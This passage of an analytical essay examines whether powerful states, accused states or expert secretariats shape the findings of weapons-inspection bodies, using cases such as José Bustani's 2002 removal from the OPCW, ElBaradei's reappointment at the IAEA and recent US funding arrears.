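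It is less clear that doubt, rather than the Russian veto, protected Syria. Stewart concedes that the veto alone might have been enough, but argues that the world has overcome such obstacles before, citing sanctions on North Korea. The comparison is weak because no permanent member vetoed those sanctions. Doubt may have made it easier for governments to avoid acting, but the campaign won few of their votes. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly adopted its annual resolution on the chemical weapons ban by 152 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions.

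### When the accused state has a point

Iraq hid a great deal from inspectors in the 1990s, but it was also falsely accused. Sellström writes that Western intelligence agencies, influenced by the ambition to topple Saddam Hussein, lost their objectivity and fed the inspectors "never-ending stories of non-compliance". After the American-led invasion in 2003, the team searching for the weapons reported finding none, and an American commission later concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong". Dismissing every Iraqi complaint as obstruction would therefore have been a serious mistake in 2003, even though it would have been right for much of the 1990s.

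Sellström blames the West for most of the propaganda over Iraq, and the Syrian government and its allies for most of the propaganda over Syria. But he criticizes the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria, which he advised and which Russian vetoes ended in 2017. He writes that many of its investigators thought from the start that the culprit was obvious, and that some "even refused to consider alternative scenarios". Their conclusions could still be right, but a complaint about bias could have had some basis even when it came from a guilty government.

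So the charge has to be tested case by case. An objection deserves more weight if it names something others can check, such as a break in the custody of a sample, and if the state making it allows access to the evidence that would settle the matter. It deserves very little weight if it would apply equally to any report.

Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Syria's new government has made important progress in clearing up the remains of Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons program since rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The OPCW's new Director-General visited Damascus in October 2026, according to the same paper. This suggests that much of Syria's earlier resistance came from Assad's need to protect himself, although his successors have their own reasons to expose him. Koblentz also reports that the United States, one of the governments that most often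 accuse others of undermining the OPCW, has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

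## The view that political boards can coexist with independent experts

Many scholars of international organizations accept that powerful members apply pressure and that accused states obstruct inspections, but do not think either has to ruin the inspectors' work. They argue that the boards are meant to be political, and that the secretariat can still become independent of any one government because it has expertise the members lack and its procedures make favoritism easier to spot.

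Defenders of this view also point to the inspectors' reputation for independence, perhaps their best argument. A government that accuses a rival of cheating can publish its own intelligence, but other governments will suspect its motives. A report from inspectors helps only if those governments believe that no member dictated it. A powerful member therefore has a selfish reason to leave the inspectors alone most of the time. The argument is weaker when a single case matters more to that member than the agency's future usefulness.

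### Why states delegate and what control they keep

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, is about what happens when one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for it. The agent usually knows more about the job and may want something different. In a treaty verification body, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is the agent. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, is a standard statement of the theory and treats international organizations as bureaucracies that governments control to varying degrees.

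The political scientist Robert L. Brown applied the theory to the IAEA in a 2012 lecture, *Controlling "the Absolute Weapon"*, which lists three benefits to members. Delegation makes their promises more credible, the agency favors technically sound policies, and it stays detached from political quarrels. A member that took control of the agency would lose much of this.

Member states still appoint the head, approve the budget, write the mandate and demand reports, but they can't supervise everything. In the early 1970s the IAEA Board negotiated a model safeguards agreement, and it approves each agreement the secretariat reaches with a state. According to Brown, the Board does not approve the subsidiary agreements, which contain the working details.

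*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al., 2022) notes that states have strengthened oversight while handing international organizations more authority, partly because some bureaucracies seemed to have overstepped their mandates. However, *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) argues that officials who help states design new organizations gain discretion even when they openly oppose what states want, though such work is much less confrontational than accusing a member state of hiding a reactor.

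An agent has more freedom when its principals disagree. Suppose the agent is the IAEA secretariat and its principals are the 35 governors on the IAEA Board. Each governor prefers some level of strictness in inspections, from 0 to 100, and reversing the secretariat's choice takes two thirds of them, or 24. If they all want 50, the secretariat has to choose 50, because they would all vote to correct anything else. If their preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it can choose anything between about 32 and 68, since fewer than 24 governors would agree to move the level in either direction. If 17 governors want 0 and 18 want 100, it can choose any level.

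The protection depends heavily on the two-thirds rule. If 18 votes were enough, the secretariat would have to choose 50 in the second case and 100 in the third. The Board needs two thirds for the budget but decides most other questions by simple majority. The two-thirds rule works against a Director General who wants another term, because 12 of the 35 governors can block the appointment. Disagreement among members therefore protects the head better in the middle of a term than at the end. It also does not stop a single strong member from lobbying the head in private, the kind of influence central to Stone's theory.

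### Where the experts' authority comes from

In principal-agent theory, states lend the secretariat its independence. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) argues that much of that independence comes from the secretariat being a bureaucracy. It builds on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that offices run by impersonal rules and specialized knowledge have power because people accept both as legitimate. An example from nuclear inspection is the "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material that the IAEA says could be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The figure reflects a choice about how much risk to accept, but governments mostly treat it as a technical standard.

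Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) supports the argument with three case studies. The International Monetary Fund used its economic expertise to intrude further into national economies, the UN refugee agency redefined who counted as a refugee, and the UN Secretariat failed to recommend intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide. None of these organizations inspects weapons. The cases also do little to recommend expert independence, and Barnett and Finnemore warn that bureaucracies can become so attached to their rules that they defeat their own purposes. Something like this happened to the IAEA before 1991, without any member having to corrupt its inspectors. They kept checking the material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons program.

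Brown is more optimistic about the IAEA. According to the publisher's description of *Nuclear Authority* (2015), people once dismissed the agency as ineffectual, but it now judges matters vital to peace and security. Brown defines authority as the ability to set rules and give orders that others believe they must obey. The IAEA gained this authority because states kept bringing it nuclear problems and it consistently produced results. It changed from a "super-power pawn" into a forum for many countries and then into an authority.

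As evidence, Brown divides the years from 1940 onward into seven periods and judges whether the IAEA's authority rose or fell in each of five fields, including nonproliferation and safety. In its first years the agency lost out to inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear community, and to bilateral arrangements between countries. It recovered under its second Director General, the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund, as the Board developed a cooperative habit known as the "Spirit of Vienna". The failure in Iraq led to wider inspection powers in the 1990s, and Brown judges that the agency's work in Iraq in 2002–03 and in Libya in 2004 reinforced its authority.

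This is good evidence that the IAEA became more important, but weaker evidence that it became independent. States may comply because they expect sanctions or an American attack if they don't, in which case the authority belongs partly to the states that would punish them. They may also keep turning to the agency because its findings suit the most powerful states. Brown acknowledges the difficult cases, calling North Korea a continuing dilemma and saying that the handling of Iran raises questions.

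### How far experts can stick to facts

A political board need not bias the evidence if experts establish the facts and member states decide what to do about them. In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) describe this as the usual arrangement in international organizations, where staff collect data, write technical reports and police compliance, and diplomats then evaluate the results. In practice, the experts' work involves a lot of judgment.

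Inspectors can't examine everything, so they sample. If a store holds 100 containers and the state has emptied 5, inspectors who open 10 at random have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one empty container. To reach 95 percent, they must open 45. Inspectors can calculate these chances, but somebody has to decide whether the extra certainty justifies more than four times the work, and whether to accept the same risk in every country.

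Experts also have to decide how much evidence is enough to report a violation. If F is the harm of a false accusation and M the harm of missing a real violation, reporting is better when the probability of a violation exceeds F ÷ (F + M). Someone who thinks a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation would report at anything above 20 percent, while someone who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad would wait for 90 percent. Two honest experts who both put the probability at 60 percent could therefore disagree about whether to report it. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and more data solves it only when the data are nearly conclusive.

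The secretariat has just as much latitude in wording its reports. After the same visit, it could report that inspectors found no sign of undeclared material or that they could not rule it out. Brown lists the secretariat's flexibility on reporting among the factors that reinforced the IAEA's authority. On the steering view, that flexibility also gives states a reason to pressure the secretariat.

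Member governments know that these choices matter. In 2013 the Director General reported to the Board on how the agency designs safeguards for each state as a whole, instead of applying the same routine to each type of facility. Members asked for clarification that September, and after consultations in 2013 and 2014 the IAEA gave them its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The clean separation of facts from politics is partly rhetorical. Louis and Maertens, who study everyday practice inside international organizations, describe how civil servants and diplomats portray politics as an obstacle to their work when it is unavoidably part of it.

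Still, experts can exercise judgment without politicizing verification. An expert who sets the sampling rate in advance and uses it for friends and rivals alike has made a value judgment without serving any member's interests. The third view therefore needs to claim only that experts' judgment does not vary with which state is under inspection, a weaker claim than its defenders sometimes make. This claim could be tested, at least in principle, by comparing many states.

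### Studies of bias in inspections, aid and staffing

Raw counts of inspections are no use for judging whether the IAEA is biased. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) described tweets that emphasized the 1,356 calendar days the agency had spent in Iran in 2012, against 180 in France, Europe's biggest nuclear power. Another tweet compared Iran's share of inspections with other members' lateness in reporting and concluded, "This is bias. Statistics don't lie." France, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not have to accept the inspections that Iran must, so the treaty alone would produce a large gap.

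A better approach is to ask how much inspection one would expect given the size of a state's nuclear industry. Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, ran regressions on the agency's figures for 2013 and 2014. Costs and days of inspection both rose almost linearly with the size of a state's safeguarded industry, which explained much of the variation in each. Robertson found this surprising because the number of ways a country could obtain bomb material does not rise simply with the size of its industry. The agency was evidently still treating states largely alike.

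This counts against widespread favoritism in routine inspections. Alliances may still explain some of the remaining variation, and the finding does not refute Stone, who would expect fair treatment in ordinary cases. It also suggests that the IAEA was even-handed partly because it followed a fairly mechanical formula. As the agency tailors inspections to individual states, it may catch more cheating, but it will also have more decisions that a member could try to influence.

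The most thorough statistical study, Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* (2017), concerns technical aid, such as equipment and training for hospitals or power plants. Here too, IAEA staff review applications and the Board approves the money. The study covers 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, or 1,313 country-years, and uses votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far each state's preferences were from those of the United States, controlling for national income, population and other factors.

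Being close to the United States did not by itself make aid more likely. Among states far from it, a seat on the Board raised the probability of receiving aid by about 10 percentage points. So did accepting the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A designated Board member about as distant from Washington as South Africa received 77 percent more money than a similar country without such a seat, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 159 percent. Getmansky gives the example of Syria, which had been receiving about $500,000 a year. While it sat on the Board in 2005 and 2006, it was approved for $1,296,000 and $838,000.

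Getmansky interprets this as aid in exchange for cooperation from states that would not otherwise cooperate. If so, politics affects the aid program, but not by rewarding American allies. The United States, which paid a quarter of the aid fund, may have been buying goodwill from its opponents. Alternatively, governors may learn how to write successful applications. The data can't distinguish states that were refused aid from states that didn't apply, and the link between Board seats and the chance of receiving aid is only marginally significant. The link also disappears for aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the most sensitive kind.

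Auditors for the US Congress complained instead that neither the State Department nor the IAEA had systematically tried to limit aid to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. Their findings, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), put that aid at more than $55 million from 1997 through 2007. The lack of limits is hard to reconcile with tight American control of the program, but we can infer little from it about inspections.

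*The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (Parizek and Stephen, 2021) tracked the nationalities of staff in 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015. Secretariats came to resemble the world's population more closely, mainly because powerful states became less overrepresented. But governments may still have influenced hiring informally. UN officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) described governments using financial contributions, personal networks and the grooming of candidates to get their people hired. Neither study is specifically about weapons inspectors, and nationality is only a rough indicator of an official's loyalty.

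Even an independent secretariat needs a board that can understand its reports. Arias and colleagues studied more than 1,600 senior appointments to the UN system from 1950 to 2022 and found that populist governments were more likely to send under-qualified representatives, but only if they led powerful countries. If the same happens on the boards of verification bodies, their most influential members may sometimes be the least able to judge the evidence.

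### What the three views predict

None of these studies tests whether inspectors' findings about violations are biased, so the dispute has to be judged on individual cases. The third view risks fitting any evidence, since its defenders can attribute any pressure to the board and any accurate report to the experts. It would be hard to defend if a secretariat changed its conclusions under pressure, or if replacing a head changed what the inspectors reported. Accurate findings would be evidence against steering but would not decide between the other two views, which both predict them.

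| Question | Powerful members steer | Accused states and allies obstruct | Boards and experts coexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and budget | Large contributors get rid of heads who cross them or withhold money, and other members give in | Accused states and their allies vote against money for investigations | Members try both, but their disagreements and the staff's routines limit the effect on findings |
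| Mandate | New powers appear when leading states want to use them against rivals | Accused states call any power that could expose them illegal | Members fight over the mandate, and the secretariat then applies it to all states alike |
| Accuracy of findings | Errors in high-stakes cases favor what powerful members wanted | Findings hold up, with gaps where a state denied access | Findings hold up, including those that embarrass powerful members |
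| Votes | Governments follow the leading states they depend on, even when the evidence is weak | Most governments follow the evidence, while the accused state's friends vote no regardless | Alliances matter, but stronger evidence wins over uncommitted governments |
| Source of evidence | States that supply intelligence and laboratories tilt the result | Suppliers' evidence survives checks, and accused states attack its origin instead | Inspectors' own checks catch selective or false information from any state |

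## Can a powerful member remove the head or cut the money?

If the steering view is right, a large contributor can remove a head who defies it, and the other members give in. Something like this happened at the OPCW in April 2002. After a campaign by the United States, the members dismissed the first Director-General, José Bustani, three years before his term ended.

### The removal of José Bustani

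Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year early, the members reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. The United States proposed the renewal, according to Bustani's letters in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). In February 2001, US Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to him that the organization's accomplishments were "very impressive", and in May 2001 the American representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work".

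By January 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States first asked Brazil to recall him, with the support of Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Brazil replied that it had no say in his future. On February 18 an American diplomat told two of Bustani's aides that Bustani had 30 days to leave if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. Ten days later the United States asked him directly to resign.

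John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, also confronted Bustani in his office. Bustani recalled in The New York Times' *To Ousted Boss, Arms Watchdog Was Seen as an Obstacle in Iraq* (2013) that Bolton gave him 24 hours to leave. Bolton remembered offering "a gracious and dignified exit". Bustani refused because the convention forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government. He argued that if he left because one member told him to, the head of every international organization would depend on the whims of its largest contributors.

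In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, inviting Bustani to resign by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, but American officials told reporters that the result proved he could no longer lead. They then asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, and the required third of the members agreed to hold it.

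The Conference, unlike the Council, ignores abstentions when it counts votes (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*). Bustani therefore wrote to foreign ministers on April 2 that a government that wanted to keep him would have to vote against the motion. On April 22 the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Many European countries and India voted with the United States. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against.

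The 48 votes were 87 percent of those cast but came from only a third of the organization's 145 members. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed 97 votes. Even under the Conference's rule, if 18 of the 43 abstaining governments had voted no, they would have saved Bustani, because 48 votes to 25 is just short of two thirds. Most governments did not vote to dismiss him, but they also didn't want to oppose the United States to keep him.

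Money was one reason. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the country had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats told The New York Times that the United States had also warned that Japan and several other countries would stop paying. Bustani put the combined American and Japanese shares at almost half the budget, enough to make the organization's collapse a real possibility.

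Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had offered to pay other members' overdue contributions in return for their votes, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). A State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the allegation. Several states reportedly paid what they owed in the days or hours before the vote, which allowed them to take part, but that does not show where the money came from.

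### Mismanagement or Iraq

The State Department circulated a list of about thirty complaints. It accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, demoralizing the staff, treating the Executive Council with disdain and launching ill-considered initiatives. Perhaps the most serious charge was that he had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him about money and verification. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, the Australian John Gee. The organization was also in trouble. It was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections that year, according to the State Department.

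Bustani did not deny the cuts, but he blamed the members. Under the financial rules of the time, the Secretariat could spend only the cash it had, and dues that arrived after December went back to the members as a surplus. In 2001 the organization's income on paper was €59.6 million, but it could spend only €56 million. The other €3.6 million would return to the members once it was paid. Late payment therefore stopped inspections as effectively as a refusal to pay. The United States owed €1.6 million in the spring of 2002, so it was not the only debtor. Bustani also accused it of capping the 2002 budget without explaining the figure.

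He also answered other charges. He said that the auditors had never reported financial mismanagement, and that every chief financial and administrative officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington. He added that he alone could not have sent inspectors to punish anyone, because an inspection plan needed four signatures. He was defending his job, and some of his points were less convincing than others. But the auditors' reports were public and the members had adopted them, so his opponents could easily have exposed a false claim about them.

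The American complaints found some support among independent observers. Trevor Findlay, who headed VERTIC, a London research group on verification, wrote that the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired". He also called the American campaign ham-fisted and partly blamed unpaid American dues for the OPCW's condition. Bustani conceded that morale was sometimes low and that the OPCW had lost six of the ten staff lawsuits decided by then. Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian disarmament group, told delegates that about a quarter of the complaints stemmed from an inadequate budget. Scott thought none of the complaints described legal grounds for dismissal, such as corruption or defying the governing organs.

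Bustani had a different explanation for the campaign. In late 2001, he said, Iraq and Libya indicated they wanted to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have required Iraq to declare its stocks and let inspectors in. His experts believed Iraq's chemical weapons no longer existed. An inspection would make this obvious, he told The New York Times, and "completely nullify the decision to invade". OPCW staff were planning a visit to Iraq for late January 2002, the month Washington approached Brazil.

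Several people involved confirmed at least part of this. In its paper, the United States complained that Bustani had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN bodies responsible for Iraq despite members' objections. Avis Bohlen, Bolton's deputy at the time, recalled that others in the administration also thought he had "stepped over some lines" on Iraq and other matters. Celso Lafer, then Brazil's foreign minister, believed that officials in Washington wanted to be free of multilateral constraints and that an independent Director-General stood in their way.

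Bolton rejected the explanation, wrongly saying that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded". Disarmament Diplomacy quotes a State Department official ridiculing the argument on March 29, 2002, a year before the invasion.

There is good evidence, some of it from the American side, that Bustani's approach to Iraq annoyed Washington. But the claim that Washington removed him so that inspectors would not discover that Iraq had no weapons depends on what American officials expected the inspectors to find. An official who believed Iraq had weapons could also have opposed OPCW inspections, for fear that Iraq would fool the inspectors and escape pressure from the Security Council. It is also doubtful that an OPCW visit would have prevented the war, since UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, and the United States still invaded.

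Bustani's management and his independence probably both contributed to his removal. He was probably a difficult manager of an organization that its members had underfunded, which gave governments a respectable reason to vote against him. But his management does not explain very well why a government that praised him in May 2001 demanded his resignation nine months later, before showing him a list of complaints. His independence, over Iraq among other things, better explains the urgency.

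Either way, this counts as steering, because the United States used its contribution to force Bustani out and nobody impartial examined its charges against him. He had offered to submit to an investigation by any independent body, and according to him the United States declined. Any effect on the inspectors' work remains unproven. The quarrel was not about whether a particular state had broken the treaty, so no finding was at stake. Bustani, who years later joined the dispute over the OPCW's Douma investigation, predicted that his successor would become "a hostage" to American decisions. Testing that prediction would require comparing inspections before and after 2002.

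### Judgment 2232

In July 2002 Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes between many international organizations and their staff. He asked the tribunal to annul his dismissal and award him his lost pay and €1 million for his suffering, which he promised to give to the OPCW's technical assistance program for developing countries. The tribunal ruled in his favor in July 2003, in *Judgment No. 2232*.

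The OPCW argued that the judges had no authority to hear Bustani's case. Its staff regulations allowed "staff members" to appeal and described them as people under the Director-General's authority, which seemed to exclude the Director-General. The judges cited the convention, which applies the same duty of independence to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". They concluded that Bustani was an international civil servant like the others and had the same right to a court.

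Second, the organization argued that the Tribunal could review only administrative decisions, and that the dismissal was a political decision by the Conference, the organization's highest political organ. The judges replied that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". The Conference's rank did not exempt it from review when it acted against an individual.

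The third obstacle was that staff had to go through an internal Appeals Council before they could sue. This would have been absurd for Bustani, who would have had to appeal a decision of the Conference to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for his successor to rule on it. The judges let him skip this step.

The Tribunal rejected one of Bustani's arguments about the dismissal, finding that the United States had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers over the Secretariat. But it accepted another, because the official reason, a "lack of confidence" in the Director-General, was extremely vague, and Bustani could reply to the American accusations only before the governments about to vote on them. The judges held that members could perhaps dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a procedure in which the person could defend himself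 "before an independent and impartial body".

Their main reason was the independence of international officials, which they called an essential guarantee for both the organizations and the officials. A fixed term protects a head because governments can't threaten to end it. If the members could dismiss the head at will, the head would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change".

Bustani also claimed that the dismissal was a misuse of authority because the United States had threatened to withhold its contribution. The judges did not rule on this claim because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, though they did say that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at American insistence. They also didn't decide whether Bustani had managed the organization badly or whether Iraq had anything to do with his removal.

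The tribunal awarded Bustani the salary he would have earned until May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He was not reinstated because he did not ask to be. The annulment removed the legal basis for his dismissal, but the OPCW had found a replacement within about two months. Bustani had said on the day of the vote that he was returning to Brazil's foreign service, and in 2013 he was Brazil's ambassador to France.

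Critics object that a staff tribunal should not second-guess a vote by states, and this objection has some legal weight. The Tribunal had held in an earlier case that parties must agree expressly to its jurisdiction where it would not otherwise have any. The OPCW had never said that the Tribunal's jurisdiction covered its head, whereas UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had decided in 1999 to write this into its Director-General's contract. The judges inferred jurisdiction from a general declaration about disputes between the OPCW and its employees. Without this inference, however, Bustani would have had no court to go to. The OPCW suggested negotiation, the good offices of a third party or arbitration, but the first two would have left him dependent on the goodwill of the governments that had dismissed him.

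People also disagree about what kind of office the head holds. In many countries, parliament can bring down a government without proving wrongdoing, because ministers hold office only while they have its confidence. If the Director-General resembles a minister, the Conference was entitled to do the same. The convention's independence clauses suggest otherwise, because a head who expects to be dismissed for displeasing a large contributor cannot easily ignore its instructions. But the judges' standard also protects heads who are merely incompetent, so members may have to keep one for years until the term expires.

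The judgment is a weak deterrent. It came fifteen months after the vote, when a successor was already in place, and the OPCW had to pay the damages, so the cost fell on all its members. If they paid in their usual shares, the United States bore about €12,000 of the €55,000 in moral damages and costs, plus 22 percent of the lost salary.

### Quieter pressure at the IAEA

No government has publicly forced out the head of the IAEA. Members usually apply pressure during the head's appointment or reappointment, when they can act without accusing anyone of misconduct.

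Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who led the agency from 1997, angered Washington in early 2003 by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Bush administration later opposed his bid for a third term, saying that heads of international organizations should serve no more than two. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him.

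The campaign failed. Twelve governors could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment, but the United States found little support and no rival candidate willing to run. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, the Board reappointed him, and he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. Unlike Bustani, he had contradicted the United States on a question of fact that mattered greatly to it, and he kept his job. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large contributor can remove anyone who opposes it. The intercepted calls do fit the steering view that powerful members work mostly in private.

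A member that helps choose a sympathetic head may not need to apply pressure later. The United States and its allies favored the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano to succeed ElBaradei. He won in July 2009 by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. If the governor who abstained had voted no, Amano would have been one vote short of the two-thirds majority he needed. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, American diplomats in Vienna reported that Amano had assured them he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including senior appointments and Iran.

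The cable is embarrassing, but it shows only what Amano told a government that had backed him. Candidates and new heads tell many governments what they want to hear, and diplomats like to report their own influence back home. The cable also records that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent. Showing that American support changed the agency's findings would require a report under Amano that departed from the inspectors' evidence in Washington's favor.

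The Director General, Rafael Grossi, has created a different problem by running for UN Secretary-General. Argentina nominated him in November 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked nominees with jobs in the UN system to consider stepping aside during the race to avoid conflicts of interest. His main rival, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, temporarily stepped down as head of the UN's trade and development agency, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026). PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports that Grossi kept his job even after the American and Israeli war against Iran put the agency at the center of attention.

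Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General creates a conflict of interest. A candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, so while his inspectors were reporting on Iran, he was seeking support from governments that had bombed Iran or defended it. *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reports that Iran declared its opposition in December 2025 because he had not condemned the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites that June. Iran's envoy invoked the UN Charter's requirement of independence, according to Middle East Online's *Iran rejects Grossi’s UN bid over failure to condemn nuclear strikes*. However, Iran's complaint is about his silence on the strikes, which does not make the inspection reports inaccurate.

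His candidacy also gave leverage over him to several governments that wanted different things. Wording on Iran that pleased the United States might have annoyed Russia or China, and any of the three could veto him. In principle, this pressure could make a head more balanced, but it could just as well make him vaguer, which would suit neither the treaty nor the Board.

Grossi's campaign for UN secretary-general has not gone well. The Security Council holds secret straw polls in which members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. He came second on October 30, with nine votes in favor and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two permanent members had opposed him earlier that month, diplomats said in ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026).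 By November 20, three did, according to Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos reported that in the tenth poll, on November 30, he received seven votes in favor and eight against, with three permanent members still opposed.

Nobody had won by December 1. Grynspan led with eleven votes but faced two possible vetoes, and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates was gaining on her (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). The polls cannot show whether Grossi softened or sharpened any report to win over the permanent members, but if he did, it did not work on most of them. If he loses, he can return to Vienna, where his term runs until late 2027, and report on Iran to a Board that includes governments he had asked for votes.

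### Money with conditions and money that just stops

The United States pays roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and about a fifth of the OPCW's, the latter down slightly from 22 percent in 2002. A government that withholds money to change a finding, or to remove the person responsible for findings, is trying to control the organization. General cuts to a government's spending on international bodies may do as much damage without being aimed at any particular result.

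The clearest American use of conditional funding at the IAEA concerned Israel's right to participate, not inspectors' findings. In September 1982, a little over a year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the General Conference narrowly voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency. Congress made further funding conditional on Israel being allowed to participate fully. The United States returned in early 1983, after the Director General, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

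Both sides politicized the agency in this episode. The majority used a check of diplomats' credentials to punish Israel for an attack, and the United States threatened to leave an organization whose inspections it needed. The American threat resembles Stone's structural power, because the agency had much more to lose from an American departure than from backing down over credentials. Still, the dispute was about who could attend the conference, and no inspector had to change a report.

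The 2002 threat at the OPCW was just as clearly conditional, and it went further because it targeted the head of the secretariat. After the vote, the State Department promised to help restore the organization's finances, and an American official indicated to Brugger that this would include faster payment of what the United States still owed. Since the offer came once the United States had got what it wanted, it is hard to believe that it had held back the money only because it was short of funds or worried about waste.

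In September 2026 the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed the OPCW for the year, although it had voted for the budget, according to a letter from arms-control experts in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). Two months later the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). If the American debt was still $17 million, it made up about three quarters of the gap. Dallafior told the staff that operations would pause in December.

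| Case | What the United States withheld or threatened to withhold | Its condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1982–83 | Participation and funding | Full rights for Israel | The Director General confirmed them, and the United States returned |
| OPCW, 2002 | The rest of its dues | Bustani's departure | Members dismissed him, and the United States promised help with the finances |
| OPCW, 2026 | Its contribution for the year | None known | The Secretariat planned to pause operations |

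The United States does not seem to have attached any demand to this money. Erath blames a general skepticism about international organizations, and the Trump administration's actual and planned departures from several UN agencies support this explanation. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that, before the reports of limited funding, the State Department itself had identified two verification agencies as directly advancing American security.

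The cuts also hurt work that Washington has long supported. By late September, Syria had destroyed just over half of the Assad-era chemical weapons found since May, under OPCW supervision. American officials have accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, which the OPCW is also examining. A government trying to steer the organization against its rivals would be unlikely to stop funding this work.

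The cuts are just as harmful without a demand attached. The OPCW's financial advisers warned in the summer of an "unprecedented circumstance" in which the organization might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections. If the Ukrainian work slows, Russia benefits as much as if it had obstructed the inspectors itself. The OPCW can do little to make a large member pay, since the United States can owe a whole year's contribution and still vote on the next budget.

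The United States did not demand that inspectors rewrite a finding in any of these three cases. The nearest thing to a budget fight over findings came in 2018, when Russia and other members voted against an OPCW budget that included money for attribution and lost. These cases show less pressure on findings than the steering view might suggest, but they include only disputes that became public. Budget records would not show whether a Director-General had toned down a report because the largest contributor was late with its payment.

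General cuts may also make a secretariat easier to steer later, because one that cannot rely on compulsory dues has to seek voluntary, earmarked gifts. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million for its work in Syria, according to *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria* (Hadawe, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The money is useful, and there is no sign that Germany wanted anything improper in return. But it covers only about 7 percent of the missing sum, and the Secretariat can't use it to inspect a chemical plant in another country that no donor cares about.

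## May the OPCW say who used chemical weapons?

Members can also restrain inspectors by limiting their mandate. When the OPCW began investigating alleged attacks in Syria in 2014, its inspectors could report that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In 2018, a divided vote of the members gave the Secretariat the power to identify those responsible, and members still disagree about whether the vote was lawful.

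### From fact-finding to naming culprits

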